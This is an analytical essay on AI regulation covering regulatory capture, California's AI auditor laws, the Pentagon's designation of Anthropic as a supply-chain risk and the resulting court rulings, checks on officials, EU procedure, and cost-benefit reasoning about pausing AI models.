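Even with thresholds, regulation could entrench the largest companies at the expense of medium-sized ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1 per cent of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 0.025 per cent from one earning $20 billion. A company just below the threshold might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger competitor. The EU's 10^25 threshold has no revenue test, so it can cover a fairly small developer that buys a lot of computing power. Entrenchment is therefore a reasonable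 concern for medium-sized developers, but a weak objection on behalf of a start-up with ten employees.

The companies' behaviour does not fit the accusation well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, although its high thresholds would have burdened few of their smaller competitors. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 in 2025. It may have done so out of self-interest, since the law requires a safety framework of the kind Anthropic already published, but it would probably also have supported the law if it sincerely feared the danger.

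Critics of a central AI regulator also fear capture by groups outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could use the regulator to protect themselves from AI. A medical association might, for instance, have a diagnostic model declared unsafe because the model is good enough to replace some of the association's members, and revenue thresholds would not prevent that.

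### California's audit laws

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the laws' authors, as saying the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because a separate Californian regime could conflict with national and international standards.

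According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires any developer to have an audit, despite the CBS headline. AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They must keep their records for ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or use anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

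SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. If somebody sues a developer over harm caused by its model, having had such an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An order Newsom signed on 18 September requires the state to publish the criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027. It also moves the auditor registry forward to 2027, although Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline.

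Large developers gain some protection in court and can afford an audit more easily than small developers can. But auditors may gain more, because AB 1405 bars unregistered competitors from their market, much like the occupational licences that Stigler regarded as a typical product of industry influence. The bill also treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. This may be sensible, since accountants already have professional rules, but it gives large accounting firms an advantage in a field where they have little technical experience.

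OpenAI's support does not show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The public has an interest in competent, independent auditors, and these laws replaced an unregulated market. The liability provisions also became less favourable to developers. An early version of SB 813 in 2025 would have given certified developers an affirmative defence against some injury claims, which is far stronger protection than making an audit "relevant". Showing capture would require evidence that OpenAI or the auditors had obtained a particular provision at the public's expense, such as one keeping audits voluntary.

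The criteria due in 2027 deserve closer attention than the company's endorsement. If they required experience that only two large firms had, or let an auditor earn most of its income from one developer, the state could turn a good law into a captured one without amending it. The stakes would also be higher than in an ordinary audit, because California's proposed shutdown power relies on licensed independent organisations for evidence.

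### Lobbying for weaker rules

Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for industry influence that weakens regulation or its enforcement. They think most plausible cases of capture in recent decades have been corrosive. One method is pre-emption, in which a national rule overrides state rules. Kwak describes a federal bank regulator's 2003 proposal to exempt national banks from many state laws. The regulator received more than 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the core of it. Some of the displaced state laws dealt with mortgage lending, which was at the centre of the financial crisis that began in 2007.

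AI companies have sought pre-emption too. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. The House then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This defeat of a well-funded industry fits Peltzman's theory better than Stigler's.

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, Xinhua reports. Later that month, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed an approach that Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. OpenAI and other companies signed the resulting voluntary accord. A company can want a binding national law and accept a voluntary accord in the meantime without contradicting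 itself. But if Congress cancelled state laws because of the accord, voluntary promises would replace developers' enforceable duties.

Federal pre-emption of state law is not in itself capture, since fifty conflicting audit regimes would waste money that developers could spend on safety. It should be judged by comparing the protection it removes with the protection that replaces it. A federal law could reduce the conflict without weakening protection by leaving state duties in force until an equivalent federal duty takes effect.

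### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best evidence concerns pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

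Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, and factories reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers changed several things together, the effect of random assignment alone is unknown.

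An AI audit requires more judgement than a smoke reading, and there are so few frontier developers and qualified auditors that random assignment would often pick the same pairs. Central payment and repeated tests would transfer to AI more easily. California's laws let a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Newsom's order also asked experts to consider placing verification staff inside frontier companies. This would let the staff see problems early, but it would also put them in the position of the bank examiner who thought of himself as one of the bank's people, so they should rotate between companies.

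The evidence is mixed on cooling-off periods, which stop officials from taking certain jobs or lobbying for a time after they leave. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when the senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for the connection. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill. A ban on lobbying one's former agency limits the use of connections and has few drawbacks, but a long ban on working in the industry at all could leave an AI regulator unable to recruit.

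Regulators already struggle to recruit because companies pay more. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel points out that the usual workarounds have drawbacks. For example, staff on loan from companies bring expertise but also divided loyalties, and the value of an advisory council depends on its members. Public money for salaries and computing power would reduce the regulator's dependence on companies, and Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government. No experiment shows how much these measures reduce capture, and they would not remove cultural capture if the new staff all came from the same three laboratories.

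A public advocate is an official who argues the public's side before a regulator. Many US states have one for electricity prices, and Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators in those states tended to allow utilities lower returns. States that create an advocate may already be less friendly to utilities, so advocates may not explain the whole difference. For AI, the advocate would need security clearance and access to test results, and would have to represent people with conflicting interests, including those who rely on a model and those it endangers.

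Several regulators are harder for a company to capture than one, provided that the company cannot choose between them. Before the financial crisis, US banks could choose, and Kwak describes one agency that seemed to attract fee-paying banks with the promise of lax supervision. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often, so a bank free to choose would have had good reason to pick the state examiners. SB 813 could give AI developers a more limited choice of this kind. To avoid duplicate work, the state must let companies reuse audits done under similar rules elsewhere, after checking for gaps. If that check is careless, developers will be able to get their audits wherever the rules are easiest.

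## What stops officials from misusing a safety power?

Officials can misuse a safety power even when no company is influencing them. The clearest US test of what restrains them began in early 2026, when the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a public dispute over military uses of its models. Two federal courts have since reviewed the label and reached opposite results.

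### The quarrel over Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and was satisfied with them, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written rules, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

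In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. The department thought a supplier should not decide what the military may do within the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Neither side described a planned operation that the limits would have blocked, so they were arguing mainly about who should set the limits.

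On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second as indispensable. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

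The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Accounts disagree on the designation's date. Just Security places it in February, while Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) gives March. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, but neither post cited legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) point out in a law-firm note to contractors. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letters on 4 March, so 3 March is the better date. No American company had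 received such a designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

### Two statutes and a four-page memo

Hegseth made two designations under separate laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The process takes place entirely inside the Pentagon and requires no notice to the company. The other law, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, the 2018 Act gives a company 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and review by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. But an agency can postpone the notice if it finds an urgent national-security need, and Hegseth made both designations effective immediately.

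The two definitions of a supply-chain risk are similar, but their differences in wording turned out to matter. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 replaces "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with the milder "manipulate".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the government's reasons in a memo dated 2 March, three days after the posts. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits if the military called for permission when it needed one.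 A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement. But Michael also wrote in the memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that claim gave Anthropic's lawyers much of their case.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, claiming that the government was punishing it for its opinions, had denied it a hearing and had exceeded both statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the bans announced in the two posts. *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that officials may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with them.

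The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Amy Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department reviewed its own decision and upheld it in early June.

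Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, mostly for Anthropic. On free speech, she relied on the officials' words and the sequence of events. Nobody in the department recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a deal, which he would be unlikely to write to someone he suspected of sabotage. From April, several agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. But it had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what contract it signed, so the refusal alone could not explain the designation.

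She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, because the government had shown no urgency. A reply would have been useful because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once it is running on military systems. The government stopped defending that part of the memo.

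Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, which does not fit a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, though Hegseth had never withdrawn it. But Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reports.

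Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who reasoned for the majority that because Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear it would build in more and might block tasks the military considered both necessary and allowed by contract. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the 2018 Act depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

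Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
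| Was Anthropic one? | No, because it stated its terms openly | Yes, because it could build further limits into Claude |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated unlawfully | No violation |
| Due process | Officials owed Anthropic notice and a hearing first | No violation |
| Effect | The designation is permanently blocked | The designation stays in force |

The different wording of the statutes explains part of the split, and Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The judges also differed over which model mattered. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If so, proof that Anthropic cannot interfere with the current Claude offers little reassurance. Lin answered that the department tests each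 new model and decides whether to install it, so concern about future versions does not justify skipping a hearing now. Her answer seems right about the hearing but less complete about the risk, because a test can miss a hidden restriction.

Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading, nearly any of them could count as a supply-chain risk if the department disliked what its models refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may extend a law about hostile suppliers to any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

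As of November 2026, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but this designation does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. No court has found that Claude is dangerous or that Anthropic sabotaged anything. Courts also have not decided whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits, or whether the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arose from the same dispute.

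### Retaliation, pretext and deference

To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

Lin also relied on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a Supreme Court case about punishing a speaker through its business partners. After a school shooting in Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated offences if it stopped working with the NRA. The Court ruled unanimously that officials may criticise a group but may not use their power over other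 companies to punish its views. Hegseth's ban on contractors worked in much the same way, as would pressure on a cloud provider to drop an AI developer. However, in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune from damages because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her conduct was unlawful.

Pretext is a broader idea, since an official's hidden motive may have nothing to do with speech. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting-rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and then looked for an agency to request it. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back to him. It also held that a secretary could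 reasonably have chosen to ask the question. A decision can therefore be defensible on its merits and still fail because the official's stated reason was not the real one. Similarly, officials could use a real jailbreak as a pretext for an order they wanted for another purpose.

The Court deferred far more to the government in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which concerned limits on entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Challengers cited President Trump's campaign promise to keep Muslims out. The majority was willing to consider his statements but asked only whether the policy could plausibly serve its stated security purpose, and upheld it 5–4. An AI developer can argue that this deference reflected presidents' unusually wide power over the entry of foreigners. Lin agreed that she owed the government deference on security matters, but found that it had no articulable basis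 for its fear of sabotage.

These tests work best against careless officials. Trump and Hegseth announced their motives online before anyone had written down a security reason. An official who said nothing in public and commissioned a plausible memo before acting would be much harder to beat in court. Lutnick's private letter in June came closer to that pattern, whatever his motives were. The pretext rule would also have done little for Anthropic in June, because it comes from the general law on agency decisions, most of which does not cover export controls. Anthropic could still have claimed retaliation, but it would have had to prove the motive without a record like the one in the Pentagon case.

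### Why selective enforcement is hard to prove

A company that suspects selective enforcement must usually find a similar company that officials left alone, and it may need the government's files to prove the comparison. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences asked for prosecutors' records on how they chose cases. The Supreme Court refused the request because the defendants had not first produced some evidence that prosecutors chose not to charge people of other races in a similar position. The rule protects prosecutors from speculative requests, but it can also block a valid claim when the evidence needed to support it is in the government's files.

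The comparison is even harder in frontier AI because there are so few companies. Suppose that five developers have comparable models and one of them has criticised the government. An official choosing at random would pick the critic 20 per cent of the time, so one order against the critic proves almost nothing. Two independent random choices would both fall on the critic only 4 per cent of the time. Anthropic faced two government actions in 2026, but they were hardly independent, and the unusual hacking abilities of its Mythos models could be a legitimate reason for the attention. Researchers found political favouritism in tariff exemptions by comparing thousands of decisions, but there will never be thousands of shutdown orders to compare.

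Courts can do little to stop officials from favouring a company by leaving it alone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the US drug regulator to act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to take no action on a suspected violation. If officials acted against one developer over a flaw in its model but ignored the same flaw in a competitor's, the developer could not easily make a court examine why.

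A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring the agency to run the same test on comparable models within a few days of any order, and to keep the results for a court. This would take little extra work if the agency already had access to the models. It would also help an honest official, who could show that the suspended model was worse.

### What standing overseers can see and do

A court can act only when somebody sues, and a company that depends on officials' goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June. Permanent oversight bodies can begin an inquiry without a complaint.

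| Overseer | What it can see | What it can order | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | Nearly all of its agency's records, and outside documents by subpoena | Nothing; it recommends | Reports, usually without the classified parts |
| US congressional committee | What the executive hands over or a court makes it hand over | Nothing alone; Congress can change the law or cut funds | Most of what it learns, under special rules for secrets |
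| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Federal records on counterterrorism programmes | Nothing; it advises | Reports, as far as secrecy allows |
| UK Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | Secret material, with security clearance | Nothing; the reviewer recommends | Reports that ministers must put before Parliament |
| UK judicial commissioner | The minister's case for a surveillance warrant | Can refuse the warrant | Findings in an annual report, with secret parts removed |

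Only the judicial commissioner can stop the official. The other overseers rely on embarrassing the official or on a legislature willing to follow up. In 2014 the US privacy board reported that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis and had done little to stop terrorism. Congress ended the programme the next year. The board deserves some credit, but Edward Snowden had already revealed the programme through a leak, when the board had barely begun to operate.

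Secrecy also limits what inspectors general can do. The defence secretary can halt an inspector's inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence if he decides national security requires it, although Congress must be told. Party loyalty can weaken oversight by a congressional committee, because the majority party normally controls its subpoenas and may not want to embarrass its own president. Hegseth's deficient letters went to six recipients in Congress, but the designation they described stayed in effect until a judge blocked it.

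### The dismissals of 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. He gave no notice and cited only "changing priorities". Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. But she refused to reinstate anyone, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

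Trump also dismissed the three Democratic members of the privacy board that January. The one remaining member could not open new investigations or issue reports on the board's behalf. Two of the three sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025. He reasoned that Congress could not have meant to let the president dismiss at will the people whose job was to check him. An appeals court suspended that ruling in July while the government appealed.

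The inspectors' offices kept working to some extent. In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspectors, under an acting head, reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending sensitive details of air strikes in Yemen from his own phone. Hegseth called the report a total exoneration and kept his job. The law only lets the inspectors find and publish facts, as they did here.

The Supreme Court has become less willing to protect independent officials from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it let Congress forbid the president to remove members of certain commissions without good cause. In 2020 it refused to extend this protection to an agency with a single powerful head. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025) it let the president keep two dismissed officials out of office while their cases continued, though it suggested that the Federal Reserve was different. One of the two officials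 sat on the board that hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers who have lost their jobs. In December 2025 the Court heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the government asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and most of the justices seemed receptive.

A legislature designing an overseer for AI could therefore place it in the legislative branch, and should not rely on a clause that forbids dismissal. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves for 15 years, and the president alone cannot dismiss him. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such an overseer could investigate a shutdown order and publish its findings but could not cancel the order. Under US law it is difficult to create a body, other than a court, that is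 both protected from dismissal by the president and able to overrule his officials.

### How the EU restrains the Commission

The EU relies more on procedure. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information or refusing to restrict a model when told to. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. It must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate.

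Article 94 adds rights borrowed from EU product-safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the company can challenge it. The company normally has at least ten working days to comment beforehand. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. In June, Anthropic received neither written reasons nor ten days to reply, though it might not have had the ten days in Europe either, because of the urgency exception.

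The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101. Companies can ask the EU's courts to annul other measures, and the EU treaties list "misuse of powers" as a ground for doing so. To prove misuse, a company needs objective and consistent evidence that the Commission acted mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated. Such claims rarely succeed, for the same reason that pretext is hard to prove in America. Companies do better by attacking the Commission's evidence. Judges allow the Commission some discretion on technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion.

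No single government can dismiss these judges, so the EU system is less vulnerable to one leader's displeasure. Its main weakness is that it is slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position. A court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in 2024, fifteen years after the fine was imposed. A company can survive a dispute that long over a fine, but many would not survive a wrongful ban lasting even a tenth as long. The Commission has never fined an AI developer under Article 101, so nobody knows how well the safeguards will work.

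### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The newest US arrangements have much less legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it as law, though Trump called it morally binding.

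A voluntary accord is hard to abuse directly because officials cannot fine a company for breaking it. The greater risk is that they could use other powers, such as export controls and military contracts, against a company that leaves the accord or interprets it differently. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, could also enforce the accord to some extent by treating a broken public promise as deception. But the president dismissed one of the agency's commissioners, which led to *Trump v. Slaughter*. If he can replace commissioners at will, he can influence which companies they pursue.

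*Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". A president can create such a body and choose its leader without Congress, but he cannot give it powers over companies unless a statute grants them. The director of national intelligence coordinates the spy agencies and has no general authority to switch off a commercial model. To stop one, the Force would have to persuade a department that has that power, probably Commerce, to use it.

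Clayton's two roles let him quickly bring together intelligence on how hostile states are using AI, but they also put the person who controls much of the secret evidence in charge of recommending what to do about it. Oversight would depend partly on which office the Force belongs to. The White House has no inspector general, and freedom-of-information law does not cover White House staff whose only function is to advise the president. If the Force belongs to Clayton's intelligence office, that office's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees can examine it, mostly in secret. However, the intelligence office held back the Ukraine complaint in 2019. A developer could sue Commerce over an order that the Force had recommended, but it might never learn what Clayton's staff had told the department.

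## How can a mistaken decision be reversed?

A developer that wins in court can have an order cancelled, but it cannot get back the weeks its product spent offline. If officials wrongly decide not to restrict a model and it is then used in an attack, the mistake is harder to correct, because no later order can undo the attack. How cautious officials should be depends partly on which mistake can still be corrected, and how soon.

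### What can and cannot be undone

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can switch it back on within hours. Fable 5 returned the day after Commerce lifted its order. Customers recover more slowly. Maldonado expects careful buyers to guard against another shutdown by splitting work between suppliers and hesitating to use the most capable American models in critical operations. She gives no figures, and some of these precautions would be prudent anyway, since ordinary faults can also take a hosted model offline.

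Trust between companies and officials may be harder to restore. Maldonado warns that companies may disclose fewer flaws if disclosure leads to recalls, which would leave officials with less evidence in the next emergency. A shutdown can also do permanent harm. A hospital that loses a diagnostic tool for a week may miss an illness, and a programmer who loses a model while repairing a security flaw may be too late to stop an attack.

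Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The developer of a hosted model can partly correct misuse by blocking a jailbreak, but any attack code that a user has already obtained will work until somebody repairs the software it targets, and any deaths it causes are irreversible.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed whether to develop a natural area when development cannot be undone. An owner who leaves a valley alone this year can still develop it next year, but an owner who floods it for a reservoir cannot restore it. If the owner will soon know more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, because the owner can still act on that knowledge. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even if the owner does not dislike risk.

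Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication would bring $100 million of benefits if the model is safe and $300 million of net harm if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20 per cent. Publishing today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20 million on average, which seems to favour going ahead. But if a perfect test will give its result in a month, the developer can wait and publish only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = $80 million. In general, if V is the uncertain net benefit of publishing,

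quasi-option value = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. Here it is 80 − 20 = $60 million, so the developer should wait if a month's delay costs less than that.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this figure, the quasi-option value, from the one economists use for business investments. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, while the investment version is the net value of postponing. Anyone arguing for a pause needs the net value, which is $50 million if the month's delay costs $10 million.

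The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says the argument requires an opportunity to learn. A pause has no option value if nobody tests anything during it. The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when a business has bought equipment with only one use. An AI start-up that loses its customers during a suspension may close for good. The same argument can therefore favour both pausing a model and keeping the pause short. Waiting is worthwhile while useful evidence is coming in, but after that each extra day needs another justification, such as a test that confirmed the danger.

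The argument for restricting a model before test results arrive is stronger for open weights than for a hosted model. If a hosted model stays online during a test, officials can still suspend it afterward, though that could be too late if somebody uses the model to do serious harm, or steals its weights, before the result arrives. Officials can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence to delay the publication of weights than to suspend a service that people already use.

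### How long should a pause last?

Suppose that officials see a 1 per cent chance that a hosted model will cause $50 billion of harm, that a pause would wholly prevent this, and that the pause costs $40 million a day. These numbers are invented too. The expected harm is 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million. If p is the probability, M the harm and c the daily cost, the pause pays for itself for

p × M / c = 500 / 40 = 12.5 days

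| Length of pause | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Net result | Probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $200 million | $500 million | Gain of $300 million | 0.4 per cent |
| 12.5 days | $500 million | $500 million | Zero | 1 per cent |
| 18 days | $720 million | $500 million | Loss of $220 million | 1.44 per cent |

The same order is therefore justified at five days but not at 18, unless new evidence raises the probability of danger above 1.44 per cent. The test from the earlier example catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If it flags this model, the probability rises to about 15 per cent, which justifies a pause of up to about 192 days. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent, and even a two-day pause is too long.

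The calculation assumes that the pause prevents all the harm. If attackers could still do half of that harm with other models, the limit falls to 6.25 days. If they could do all of it, as Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak implies, no pause is worthwhile. Before officials restrict an American closed model, Maldonado would make them show that nobody can get the same capability from an open or foreign one. Checking every model would take too long in an emergency, but officials could check the few strongest.

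It also assumes that somebody repairs the model before the pause ends. If the repair takes 18 days and the full danger returns when officials lift the order before it is finished, a five-day pause achieves very little. The daily cost may also change, since customers who wait for a week may leave in the third week.

An official who has already paused the model should ignore what the pause has already cost. On day 13, if the repair is five days away, continuing costs another $200 million and still prevents $500 million of expected harm. Continuing therefore makes sense, even though an 18-day pause would not have been worth starting. But if the repair keeps slipping, the official can make the same argument on day 18 and again on day 23. If the official writes down the pause's expected length at the start, a reviewer can see when this is happening.

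Some harms have no market price. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $13 million, based on how much money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death. At that rate, $50 billion corresponds to about 3,800 deaths. The method does not work for a harm such as human extinction. If officials value extinction at $50 trillion, a 1 per cent chance justifies a pause of 34 years, and a one-in-a-million chance still justifies more than a day. If they treat the harm as infinite, the formula sets no limit on the length of the pause. They should then ask how much the pause reduces the danger, because a pause that only delays a catastrophe by 18 days prevents almost nothing. They also need a limit that does not depend on their own estimate, such as a sunset clause.

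### Delayed releases in Britain and the EU

There are few good figures on the losses caused by caution. Smith writes that companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. These figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI that covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases of delay or withholding mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The report has not been formally peer reviewed.

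The main regulatory barrier was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The figures are therefore weak evidence about safety rules such as Britain's clause on AI incidents. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

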